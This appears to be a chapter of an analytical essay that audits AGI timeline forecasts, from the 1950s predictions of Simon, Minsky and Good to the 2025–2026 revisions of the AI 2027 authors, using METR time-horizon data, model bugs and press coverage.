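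5. **Does the new forecast risk a dated failure?** This is the question that Lakatos would have asked about a series of revisions. The new date should come with a nearer prediction that could prove wrong first, and with a probability for it, so that anyone can work out what another miss should cost.

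## Early predictions and the saying that human-level AI is always twenty years away

People who distrust AGI forecasts often say that AGI has always been twenty years away. They usually mean that forecasters keep pushing the date back, and that today's dates will fail as the earlier ones did. The oldest forecasts are useful for checking this because their deadlines passed decades ago and the forecasters had time to explain what they got wrong.

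### What the founders predicted

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon gave the banquet speech at a meeting of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. He had written it with Allen Newell, his partner on an early program that found proofs of mathematical theorems. Simon and Newell published it in 1958 as *Heuristic Problem Solving*. It contains four predictions for the next ten years, which Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints:

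| Prediction for 1967 | What happened |
|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition" | IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the champion, in 1997 |
| A computer will "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" | Not by 1967; in 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, which a person had posed in the 1930s |
| A computer will write music that critics accept "as possessing considerable aesthetic value" | Computers composed music, but Simon and Newell hadn't said which critics had to accept it |
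| Most theories in psychology will be computer programs, or statements about such programs | Many psychologists took up ideas from computing, but most theories did not take this form |

Simon and Newell gave a deadline and, for chess, stated their one condition in advance. But they gave no probabilities, and they set no date for their boldest claim, that machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future".

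When a professor asked about the chess prediction in 1998, Simon replied by email that he regarded the four predictions as "a highly successful exercise in futurology". According to the encyclopedia.com entry *A Prediction Ahead of its Time*, he also noted that he had been off by a factor of four on chess, which took forty years instead of ten. That is a fair measure of his error, but "highly successful" is the "off on timing" defence that Tetlock heard from his experts. Simon deserves some credit for the direction, because people who knew chess well had found the idea laughable, though he was wrong to predict a champion within ten years.

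Simon's most quoted prediction is that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers often date it to 1965, when it appeared in one of his books. Muehlhauser (2016), who looked up many early forecasts in their original context for Open Philanthropy, traces it to 1960, which makes the deadline 1980. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in rough manual work, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services. Muehlhauser takes this as a sign that Simon may not have meant human-level AI.

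That reading is generous. In economics, a worker can have a comparative advantage at a task even if a machine does it better, as long as the machine's lead is bigger at other tasks. Simon's remarks about jobs therefore don't soften his claim about what machines would be able to do, which proved wrong. His much milder forecast about jobs has proved more accurate.

Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, wrote in a 1967 book that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". If a generation is thirty years, his prediction had failed by 1997. Muehlhauser doesn't mention Minsky later assessing this prediction, or Simon later assessing the one he made in 1960.

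The journalist Brad Darrach (1970) attributed an even bolder prediction to Minsky, who may never have made it. In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, an article about a robot for *Life* magazine, Darrach quoted him as expecting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. The machine would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Darrach added that other researchers thought this was wishful, and that many wanted to allow fifteen years.

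Minsky denied the quotation when he saw it in print, wrote a long rebuttal, and later told an interviewer that Darrach had made it up. He disowned the prediction years before its deadline, so his denial doesn't look like an excuse made after a missed date. The prediction would also have been a sharp change from the generation he had allowed in 1967. Muehlhauser lists other reasons to doubt the article. Bert Raphael, who helped build the robot, said that nobody had demonstrated it to Darrach, although the article describes it rolling down a corridor and pushing a block off a platform. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald".

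Minsky later said that he had agreed with John McCarthy, another founder of the field, that an intelligent system would take "from four to four hundred years". Nobody could show that prediction to be wrong before the 24th century. Muehlhauser could trace Minsky's use of the line back only to 1981.

The mathematician I. J. Good revised his dates in public. In 1959 he guessed that a "really useful artificial brain" would take twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a range from 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he named 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity, around 1994, give or take ten years. Between 1959 and 1970 his central estimate had moved fifteen years later, from 1979 to 1994. Even the earliest year in his first range had not yet arrived, so the lack of such a machine by 1970 explains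 little of the change. Either he had come to think the problem was harder or he was now forecasting a more capable machine. His last range ended in 2004, so he was wrong too, but because he gave ranges, readers can measure his error.

Many of their colleagues were more cautious. At a panel in 1961, Minsky offered to bet that a computer would eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce of Bell Labs replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected human-level AI within twenty years, 32% in twenty to fifty years and 42% in more than fifty years.

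Muehlhauser found that most AI researchers had become wary of such predictions by the early to middle 1970s. He drew on a search for old forecasts that turned up only three individual ones published between 1971 and 1992, two of them by the roboticist Hans Moravec. So for about twenty years, hardly any expert was publicly saying that human-level AI was twenty years away. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about "expert systems", programs that copied a specialist's decisions in one narrow area. At its height, in 1984, senior researchers warned their colleagues that exaggeration could bring on an "AI winter".

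### Counting the predictions

Armstrong and Sotala tested the saying on a larger collection. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had searched the literature on behalf of the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI) and found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the middle of a range, the year to which someone gave a 50% chance, or a survey's median answer. If a prediction covered only a somewhat weaker or stronger kind of AI, he used its date unchanged.

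Of the 95 predictions, 34 were for a date 16 to 25 years ahead. This is a real cluster, but nearly two thirds of the predictions fell outside that range, and experts often disagreed by fifty years.

Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, since 21 of 62 expert predictions fell in the cluster, against 13 of 33 from non-experts. This finding spread widely, but it came from misreading a spreadsheet. Katja Grace, whose project AI Impacts collects evidence about the future of AI, pointed out in *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* that the published data didn't record who was an expert. The column Armstrong and Sotala had used showed how each person had reached the prediction, and 62 entries were labelled "expert authority", meaning roughly that the prediction rested on an expert's unexplained judgement.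 Ray Kurzweil and Good, among others, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the kind of person who had made them. The last column comes from AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, which gives the median year by which people in each group thought AI more likely than not:

| Group | Share 10–25 years ahead | Share over 75 years ahead | Median year, predictions since 2000 |
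|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |
| All | 36% | 22% | 2042 |

The groups are small, and the last column covers only six futurists and six "others". Still, predictions seem to have depended a good deal on what people worked on. The AGI researchers may be optimistic because they know more, or because people who think AGI is near are more likely to work on it. Grace (2015), in *Update on all the AI predictions*, thought there was a selection effect of this kind, and another because predictions of early dates are more likely to be published. When AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people, the survey dates were about a decade later.

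AI Impacts also cleaned the data. It removed duplicates, survey summaries, entries that weren't about general AI, and repeated predictions by the same person within ten years, and it added some missing predictions, which left 65. Predictions from before and after 2000 looked about equally far ahead, which seems to support the saying. But most of the predictions came from a single twenty-year span, so the distance had little time to change. Six predictions from before 1980 were unusually short. All six fell below the overall median distance, which had a 1 in 64 chance of happening by luck. That median was thirty years, not the twenty in the saying.

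The sample is also narrow. By Muehlhauser's count, 46 of the 65 predictions came from the first AI scientists, from a close-knit group of futurists that formed in the 1990s, or from one blogger's interviews in 2011 and 2012. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) cites an AI Impacts estimate that people had made around 1,300 public predictions by 2018.

The same data also made it possible to test the theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save their own lives. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, named it the Maes-Garreau law in 2007, after Pattie Maes of MIT and the writer Joel Garreau. According to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*, Maes looked at people who had predicted that humans would copy their minds into computers and found that each expected it to happen around the time they would turn seventy, but she didn't keep the data.

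Predictions of human-level AI don't follow the pattern. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy in 55 cases, and only 12 of the dates fell within five years of the expected death. If the pattern held, older people would give much nearer dates than younger ones, but AI Impacts found a correlation of only −0.017 between age and the predicted wait. The pattern might still hold for mind copying, which offers the predictor a more direct hope of survival than human-level AI does.

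### Whether earlier failures mean that the next date will fail

Until a one-time event happens, every predicted date for it that has passed was wrong. All the expired dates for AGI would therefore have been wrong whether AGI is one year away or a hundred. For example, by 1996 every expired date for a computer chess champion had been wrong, beginning with Simon and Newell's, but Deep Blue beat the world champion the following year.

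Most of the predictions in the collection haven't failed yet. The median of Armstrong's 95 dates was 2030, so in 2026 at least half of them had not yet passed. Armstrong and Sotala found 15 predictions that had already failed by 2012, and thought it damning that these had named dates about as far ahead as the rest. But a prediction made in 1990 could have failed by 2012 only if it named a date within 22 years, so the failed predictions were bound to include few with distant dates.

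The 15 failures also don't count as 15 separate pieces of evidence, because most of them covered overlapping years. The predictions came mostly from different people. If Good predicts 1978 and Kurzweil, a generation later, predicts 2029, neither has changed his own date. Even one person who always predicts that human-level AI is the same number of years away may be consistent, if he thinks the chance of it arriving is the same each year.

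A failed forecast should reduce trust in the method behind it. Simon and Newell had a few programs that worked on small, tidy problems and concluded that programs would soon solve much harder ones. Because they were wrong, we should start with less trust in a forecaster today who reasons from a handful of impressive demonstrations. A forecaster who extrapolates a trend measured over many years is using a different method and should be judged separately.

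That forecaster also has to say whether AI requires a new idea. Armstrong and Sotala point out that people are fairly good at predicting how long steady work will take but bad at predicting when someone will have a new idea. Many of the predictions Armstrong and Sotala read assumed that AI would arrive once computers matched the brain in speed or size. Such a forecast is only as good as the argument that no new idea is needed, which was often missing.

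Seventy years of AI research without AGI justify a low yearly chance of AGI for someone who knows nothing else about AI. Experts' forecasts differ by fifty years, which justifies wide ranges. In the 1960s, people who knew the field best were wrongly confident that AGI would arrive within ten or twenty years, which is a reason to ask for specific evidence from anyone who is that confident now. This early record doesn't show that every forecast about AI is too early. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus had underestimated progress on AI benchmarks. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reports that AI could write simple sorting programs in 2021, five years earlier than experts had forecast, but that robots still couldn't fold laundry as well as the best humans that year, when experts had expected them to.

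Since 2020, many forecasts of human-level AI have moved earlier. If it were always twenty years away, they should have moved later by about a year every year. Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of AI 2027, gave probabilities in 2018 that imply a median of roughly 2070, about fifty years away. By the end of 2022 his median was 2027, about five years away. Medians on Metaculus and in surveys of AI researchers also moved closer to the present.

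The new dates may still be wrong, and a sceptic can reasonably suspect another wave of optimism like that of the 1960s. But that suspicion is a different claim from the saying, and it needs its own test. If someone treats a later date as proof that AGI never gets closer, and an earlier date as proof of hype, no forecast could count against their view. They could fix this by naming a year by which they expect the typical median forecast to be twenty years away again.

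## The AI 2027 authors lengthen their forecasts, 2025 to January 2026

Kokotajlo's median date for AGI stayed at 2027 until February 2025, when he began moving it later. Two months after that, he published a story in which AI overtakes humanity in 2027. Critics said he had postponed a failed prophecy. He and his co-author Eli Lifland left an unusually full, dated record of their beliefs, so anyone can check the accusation in detail.

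### The scenario and its date

Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027 in April 2025. Lifland, who has a strong record in forecasting competitions, was a co-author. In its scenario, AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. In 2027 they become good enough at coding to speed up AI research, and each generation of AI helps build a better one. Superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, arrives by early 2028. The United States and China race each other and cut corners on safety, and in one ending AI kills everybody by the middle of 2030.

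When *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Scott Alexander, who helped write it, called it an "80th percentile fast scenario" in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, meaning there was about an 80% chance that AI would advance more slowly.

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), a separate forecast published to support the story, estimated when an AI company would have a superhuman coder. It defined this as an AI that does the coding in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The company also had to be able to run 30 copies of the AI for each of its research engineers, using 5% of its computing budget. Lifland's median was 2030, with an 80% chance of arrival between 2026 and some time after 2050. Jurkovic's was 2028, with a range from 2026 to 2040. Three forecasters from the company FutureSearch had a combined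 median of 2033. FutureSearch (2025) later pointed out that its forecasters had expected the wait to be about three times as long as Lifland and Jurkovic did.

In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the team chose 2027 because it was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Kokotajlo's median had moved later by the time they published, but nearly everyone on the team still thought 2027 was one of the most likely years. Alexander gave the same reason at the launch and added that the date "would be annoying to change".

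### Both men's medians since 2018

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the AGI medians that the two men had held over the years:

| Date of the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 (inferred) | Not known |
| Early 2020 | 2050 (inferred) | Not known |
| November 2020 | 2030 | Not known |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
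| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| December 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Middle of 2024 | 2027 | 2035 |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July 2025 | 2028 | 2033 |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The oldest figures are rough. In 2018 Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance of human-level AI by 2040, and Lifland later guessed that this implied a median of around 2070. The forecasts also used different milestones. Kokotajlo's November 2020 forecast was for a "point of no return", and his forecast three years later was for AI that could do 99% of fully remote jobs.

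Their revisions came in runs, like those in the economic forecasts that Nordhaus checked. Kokotajlo moved his date earlier four times in a row, then later four times in a row. Lifland moved his earlier five times before first moving it later. Time passing without AGI may explain a little of the moves to later dates, but none of the moves to earlier ones. One explanation, from Lifland, is that in 2021 he discounted short timelines because he thought people who work on AI safety were biased towards them, and he gave up that discount over several years as AI systems kept beating his expectations.

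### METR's time horizons

Much of the 2025 forecast rested on measurements by METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do. METR times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to AI systems. A system's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes half the time. Its 80% time horizon is shorter because it must complete four tasks in five. In March 2025, the 80% horizon of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 15 minutes. METR had found that 50% horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and about every three and a half months from 2024 on.

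Lifland and Jurkovic extended this trend until it reached the horizon they thought a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic put this at 240 hours, or a month and a half of work, which is about ten doublings from 15 minutes. If every doubling takes 4.5 months, their central estimate, the horizon reaches 240 hours near the end of 2028. But they also gave at least a 40% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before, in which case it reaches 240 hours in August 2027. Their full model then added time for making the system fast and cheap, and subtracted time because AI would help AI researchers along the way.

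Kokotajlo said in November 2025 that progress seemed somewhat slower than in the scenario. Whether METR's measurements supported him depends on which predicted curve they are compared with. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) found that 80% horizons had grown at 0.66 times the pace shown in the graph originally shared. But that graph was wrong, and the ratio was 1.04 when the comparison used a typical run of the model in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, as in the story. The measurements alone therefore gave Kokotajlo and his coauthors little reason to move their dates later.

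### The trial that found a slowdown

METR also ran a randomised trial of AI coding tools in the first half of 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. They took 19% longer on the tasks where AI was allowed. They had expected AI to save them time, and afterwards they still believed it had.

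The result mattered because the authors' forecasts depend on a feedback loop in which AI helps researchers build better AI, so the later stages come sooner. The authors had assumed that AI was already giving researchers some help by early 2025, and the trial suggested that they had overestimated it. Lifland cited the trial in July 2025 as one of his two reasons for moving his median from 2031 to 2033.

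The trial is only moderately strong evidence for a later date. People who know a large project very well have the least to gain from an assistant that doesn't, and the tools improved quickly after the trial. Anthropic later surveyed its technical staff, whose median estimate was that AI doubled their coding output. That suggests an earlier date, but the survey relies on the kind of self-report that proved unreliable in the trial.

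### Errors in the timelines model

Lifland's other reason in July was that the model had contained mistakes. He had already revised it in May 2025 after feedback from readers. The revision moved the simpler version's median from 2027 to 2029 and the more detailed version's from 2028 to 2030.

In June a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the code and the reasoning behind it. He mainly criticized the curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second takes 4.05 and the third about 3.6, and the infinite series adds up to 45 months. The time horizon therefore becomes infinite at the end of 2028, wherever it started. A Reddit user had started the model at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, and its most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026.

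He also fitted two curves to METR's data. Both matched the past about equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. METR had only eleven data points, too few to determine which curve to use, so the forecasters had chosen by judgement. In the more detailed version of the model, they had fitted a curve to scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, but then entered their own dates instead of the curve's. The graph they had been sharing on social media had not come from the model.

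Lifland and Kokotajlo thanked titotal, paid him $500 under their reward scheme for finding errors, and agreed that the graph was misleading. They dropped one of their arguments for the accelerating curve but did not accept his main conclusion. Lifland argued that forecasters have to estimate important quantities even without data, and that going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks is probably easier than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks, so doublings would eventually speed up. He also pointed out that, under the revised model, the chance of superhuman coders arriving by the end of 2027 was still roughly 25% to 40%.

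Lifland is right that leaving out a factor for lack of data amounts to assuming that the factor has no effect. But titotal showed that the dates depended on the authors' intuitions much more than the charts and code suggested. In December 2025 the authors added a note to the forecast saying that it relied substantially on intuitive judgement, which readers had needed to know in April.

The authors also disclosed a plain bug in December. The model has to estimate how much AI speeds up research at each point on the way to a superhuman coder. Suppose it speeds research up by a factor of 1.1 today and 8.5 at the end. Halfway there, the intended formula gives 1.87:

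1 + 0.1 × √(7.5 / 0.1) = 1.87

The code applied the same steps to the whole factor instead of to the part above 1, and gave 3.06:

1.1 × √(8.5 / 1.1) = 3.06

The simulated researchers therefore got far too much help from AI in the middle years. The authors estimate that this error moved the model's median date for a superhuman coder about nine months earlier.

### The December 2025 model

At the end of December the team replaced the old model with *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025), which covers the whole path from current systems to superintelligence. It predicts the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model did. The team attributes much of this change to a lower estimate of how much AI will speed up AI research before it can do all the coding. When elifland, bhalstead and colleagues (2025) first posted *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* on LessWrong,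 they gave the difference as about three years, but they later changed the figure.

The slowdown trial, the bug and the new model all concern how much AI speeds up research before it automates coding, so they are not three independent reasons for a later date. If that speedup turns out to be large, much of the lengthening of the forecasts will have been a mistake.

Both men adjusted the model's dates in their own forecasts. In January 2026 Lifland forecast the full automation of coding a year and a half later than the model did, and AGI a year and a half earlier. He thought the model made the last stretch to AGI too slow because it ignored AI's effects on chip design and the wider economy. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) provides an outside check, borrowing from their model but using fewer and more conservative assumptions. Its median date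 for the almost complete automation of AI research and development is late 2032, between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates for AGI.

### How much of the change came from waiting

Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI moved from the middle of 2028 to December 2030, a shift of about 2.4 years. He had originally said only "2028", which the team's account treats as the middle of the year, so the true shift could be up to six months longer or shorter. Nine months without AGI should have made his median somewhat later even if he had learned nothing else.

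The size of that effect depends on how likely he had thought AGI was in those nine months. He didn't publish the figure, but Jurkovic, who also had 2028 as a median for the superhuman coder, gave the coder less than a 10% chance of arriving before 2026, and AGI should take at least as long. If Kokotajlo gave AGI a 3% chance of arriving in the nine months and about 12% a year around his median, then once those months had passed without AGI, his new median would fall where his old cumulative probability reached 51.5%, which is 3% plus half of the remaining 97%. The extra 1.5 points would move his median about a month and a half later. A 10% chance for the nine months would have moved it by five months.

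The passage of time alone therefore explains only one or two months of the 29-month shift, or five at most. The remaining two years or more must come from evidence or from correcting mistakes.

His own explanations only partly account for this. His largest shift, a year and a half, came between April and August, and he attributed it to a good conversation with Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose arguments for a later date he broadly accepted. By November, a month before the team published the new model, he was already saying "around 2030". The model can directly explain only the last few months of his shift, though as one of its authors he had probably seen early results. It had more influence on Lifland, who cited its intermediate results when he moved from 2033 to 2035 in November.

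### "Officially postponed"

In November, Kokotajlo said his date was now around 2030, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has set his own tests for AGI, quickly responded. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Marcus wrote that the United States had built its national policy around an idea with no sound analysis behind it. He reported that Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, was angry because he felt misled. Vice-President JD Vance had appeared to refer to AI 2027 in an interview that May, so the story had reached policymakers.

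In January 2026, the *Guardian* reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline", in an article the Irish Examiner reprinted as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. It gave the early 2030s instead of 2027 for fully autonomous coding, and 2034 as the new date for superintelligence. It did mention that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess. The business magazine *Inc.* was less careful. Its article, *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), opened by saying that Kokotajlo had predicted the end of the world for April 2027, although humanity survives for another three years after that in the AI 2027 scenario.

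The authors replied that the articles compared numbers of different kinds. The scenario's 2027 was a mode. Some reporters set it against Kokotajlo's new median, which would have been later than his mode even if he had never changed his mind. Others set it against the output of the new model, whose website used Lifland's parameters by default, and presented the result as Kokotajlo's view. The choice of figures makes a large difference:

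| Comparison | Old date | New date | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence: the scenario against the date in the press | Early 2028 | 2034 | About 6 years |
| AGI: Kokotajlo's medians | 2028 | December 2030 | About 2.4 years |
| AGI: Lifland's medians | 2031 | January 2035 | About 3.5 years |

The authors are right about the numbers. Both men had lengthened their forecasts, but Kokotajlo's had moved less than half as much as the headlines implied. No predicted date had passed either, since 2027 was still a year away.

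Marcus overstated his case in a different way. He wrote that even Kokotajlo now agreed with him that AGI probably wouldn't arrive this decade. That was only just true, because Kokotajlo's median was 2030 and he still gave it nearly even odds. Marcus then claimed that AGI was not coming during Donald Trump's second term "and never was". Kokotajlo's revision doesn't support that degree of certainty, since a forecaster with a median of 2030 can easily give a 30% chance of AGI by January 2029, when the term ends.

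The authors were less convincing about who was to blame for the confusion. They had published their medians in April 2025. Kokotajlo's was in a footnote on the scenario's front page, Alexander's launch post had the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", and Kokotajlo told interviewers that spring that he would now guess 2028. But few people who hear about a story called AI 2027 read its footnotes. On Lawfare's podcast, Kokotajlo described the scenario as one of many possible futures and also as the one that "seems most likely to us". That describes a mode, but a listener could easily take it for a prediction. In January 2026 the authors conceded that they had not reported their old medians very prominently. They added a paragraph about their uncertainty to the scenario's foreword and changed the website's default to Kokotajlo's parameters.

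*Comments on AI 2027*, a LessWrong post from April 2025, called the scenario's title very odd because its authors' median forecasts for a superhuman coder were later than 2027. If those medians were right, the post argued, the warning "will be falsified immediately before it is needed". One of the authors replied that 2027 was roughly everybody's modal year, the single year they thought most likely. That explains why they set the story in 2027, but it doesn't answer the objection, which was about what the public would conclude in 2028 if nothing had happened. By the end of 2025, the public was already concluding that the warning had been wrong.

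### The authors grade themselves

In February 2026 the authors checked the scenario's predictions for 2025. For each numerical prediction, they calculated the actual pace of progress relative to the scenario's, so 1 means on pace and 0.5 means half as fast. They averaged the results within categories such as computing power, revenue and benchmark scores, and then across categories. The overall result was between 0.58 and 0.66, which they summarised as roughly 65% of the scenario's pace.

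| Measure | AI 2027's prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs | 85% by the middle of 2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's yearly revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A company valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top AI company over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |
| Growth of 80% time horizons | 1 | 1.04 against the model, 0.66 against the faulty graph |

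They judged that computing power was mostly on pace, but that AI was speeding up research much less than they had predicted. They thought most of their predictions without numbers had come true. For example, AI agents that book trips or order food had appeared and had struggled to find users.

In the story, the leap from automated coding to superintelligence fills 2027, from 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing both figures by 65% gives 32 and 51 months, so the leap would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors expect computing power and the number of researchers to grow more slowly in later years, and after adjusting for this they arrived at mid-2028 to mid-2030.

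They deserve credit for publishing a grade this low, which is more than most forecasters do. But the same people wrote the predictions, interpreted them and chose how to average them. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. At 84%, the leap would begin around May 2027. They preferred categories because seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power, which is a reasonable argument. The lower grade makes their 2025 predictions look worse, but it also supports their earlier decision to lengthen their timelines.

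The estimate of how much AI speeds up research scored only 17%. Second Thoughts, a blog that had examined the grading, reproduces an exchange in which the authors explained that most of the shortfall came from revising their view of where AI had stood at the start of 2025. They now thought that AI helped researchers about as much at the end of 2025 as they had once believed it did at the beginning. The score therefore mixes their error about the starting point with the progress since then, and is a poor measure of that progress.

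Readers objected to some of the grades given to predictions without numbers. One asked in AI Futures Project's own comment section how the descriptions of Agent-1, the story's AI system for late 2025, could be mostly correct when no real system had come near the time horizon that the team's graph gave it. Another complained that the scenario never defined "frequently updated" models. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review from the autumn of 2025, reached a much more favorable conclusion from the same facts, finding the world only about a month behind the story.

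Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, written jointly with the AI Futures Project, offers a partly independent comparison. It analyses a survey in which people forecast AI progress over 2025. Respondents expected a top score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, and the best system reached 81%. They also underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue by about half. Other forecasters thus also guessed too high on this benchmark and too low on revenue, which suggests that the AI 2027 authors were not especially biased towards fast progress on these two measures.

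### The five questions applied

Both men had put their beliefs on record before they changed them. Kokotajlo's dated public statements go back to 2018, and few forecasters in any field could produce as much. But most of the record consists of medians, which makes it weaker than it looks. Without the probabilities for each year, an outsider can only estimate how much the forecast should have changed as the months passed, and can't work out exactly how much a miss in 2027 should count against the forecast.

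The December model replaced the superhuman coder milestone with the Automated Coder, an AI so useful for coding that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work. The forecasters acknowledge that this is somewhat easier to reach. Comparing the old and new coding dates therefore understates how far the forecast moved, so the AGI medians are the safer comparison. The forecast's conditions stayed the same. The April version assumed no catastrophic war or pandemic and no deliberate slowdown, and the forecasters never attributed the later dates to a broken condition.

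Evidence has moved these forecasts in both directions. In December 2024 Lifland shortened his timeline, partly because AI systems had scored higher on RE-Bench than he expected. Seven months later he lengthened it after a trial found that AI tools slowed people down. Both authors shortened their forecasts again in 2026. People who only wanted to protect a 2027 date would not have moved it later before 2027 arrived.

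The size of the change is harder to defend. Lifland's forecast moved later by about three and a half years, which is consistent with the model's shift of three to five, and he gave a reason for each step. Kokotajlo made his largest change because of an argument that he endorsed but didn't quantify. Part of Lifland's change came from fixing the model rather than learning something new about AI. Someone who finds a bug should correct the forecast at once, as Carlsmith did when he noticed that his estimates were inconsistent. But the correction also means that the model's April dates were earlier than the authors' assumptions justified, which gives readers a reason to trust the next version somewhat less.

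In February 2026 they offered an early test of the scenario by listing what a world on its schedule would look like by the end of that year: a leading AI company with $55 billion in yearly revenue and a valuation of $2.5 trillion, and AI that makes software research 1.9 times as fast. The old model, run at the scenario's speed, implied an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks, and the new one implied about a year, which is more than fifteen times as long. A four-month horizon in December 2026 would therefore be ahead of schedule under the old model and behind it under the new one. All of these markers test the scenario's pace, which neither man expected the world to keep. To test their new medians, they would have had to say what they expected to see by the end of 2026 if AGI was coming in 2030 or 2035, and how confident they were of seeing it.

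## The same authors shorten their forecasts, April to November 2026

In January 2026 Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was December 2030 and Lifland's was January 2035. By November they had shortened their forecasts three times and expected AI to become capable of taking over AI research in 2027.

| Date of the forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
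| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Middle of 2028 | Middle of 2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is roughly an AI that a company would rather use by itself than rely on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In his first forecast, published in August, Brendan Halstead, who works on the model with them, predicted the Automated Coder for January 2029. AI research includes coding, so his median for SAR should have been at least as late. In November he also expected SAR in 2027.

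### April: faster doublings and a shorter requirement

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, gave four main reasons for the first change. Two were METR's new version of its time horizons, which rose faster than the old version, and new results for Google's Gemini 3, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

The third reason, which combined data with judgement, was that both men now thought time horizons were doubling faster. Their earlier estimate was every 5.5 months. Kokotajlo now said 4 months and Lifland 4.5, partly because of the new measurements and partly because they had re-examined the old ones. The fourth reason was Kokotajlo's judgement about the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need. He cut it from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

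In a rough calculation, lowering the requirement from three years of work to one explains between a quarter and a third of the change in the forecast. This assumes that the 80% horizon was one hour in January 2026, a working year has 2,000 hours, and every doubling takes equally long. The horizon then has to double about 12.6 times to reach three years and 11 times to reach one. At 5.5 months per doubling, three years of work is 69 months away. Shortening the doubling time to 4 months reduces the wait to 50 months, and lowering the requirement as well reduces it to 44. If Kokotajlo had lowered the requirement first, that step would have saved about 9 months instead of 6. The real split may differ because the doublings get faster over time in the authors' model.

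Lifland's median also moved about a year and a half earlier, even though the authors list no cut in his requirement and he shortened his doubling time by less than Kokotajlo did. Most of the April change therefore doesn't seem to depend on Kokotajlo's new requirement.

Kokotajlo lowered the horizon requirement but kept the same definition of an Automated Coder. The horizon was only a way of estimating when one would arrive, so lowering the requirement didn't move the goalposts. But nobody can check whether the requirement is right until an Automated Coder exists. He may also have counted Opus 4.6 twice, once through its measured horizon and once through his impression of it.

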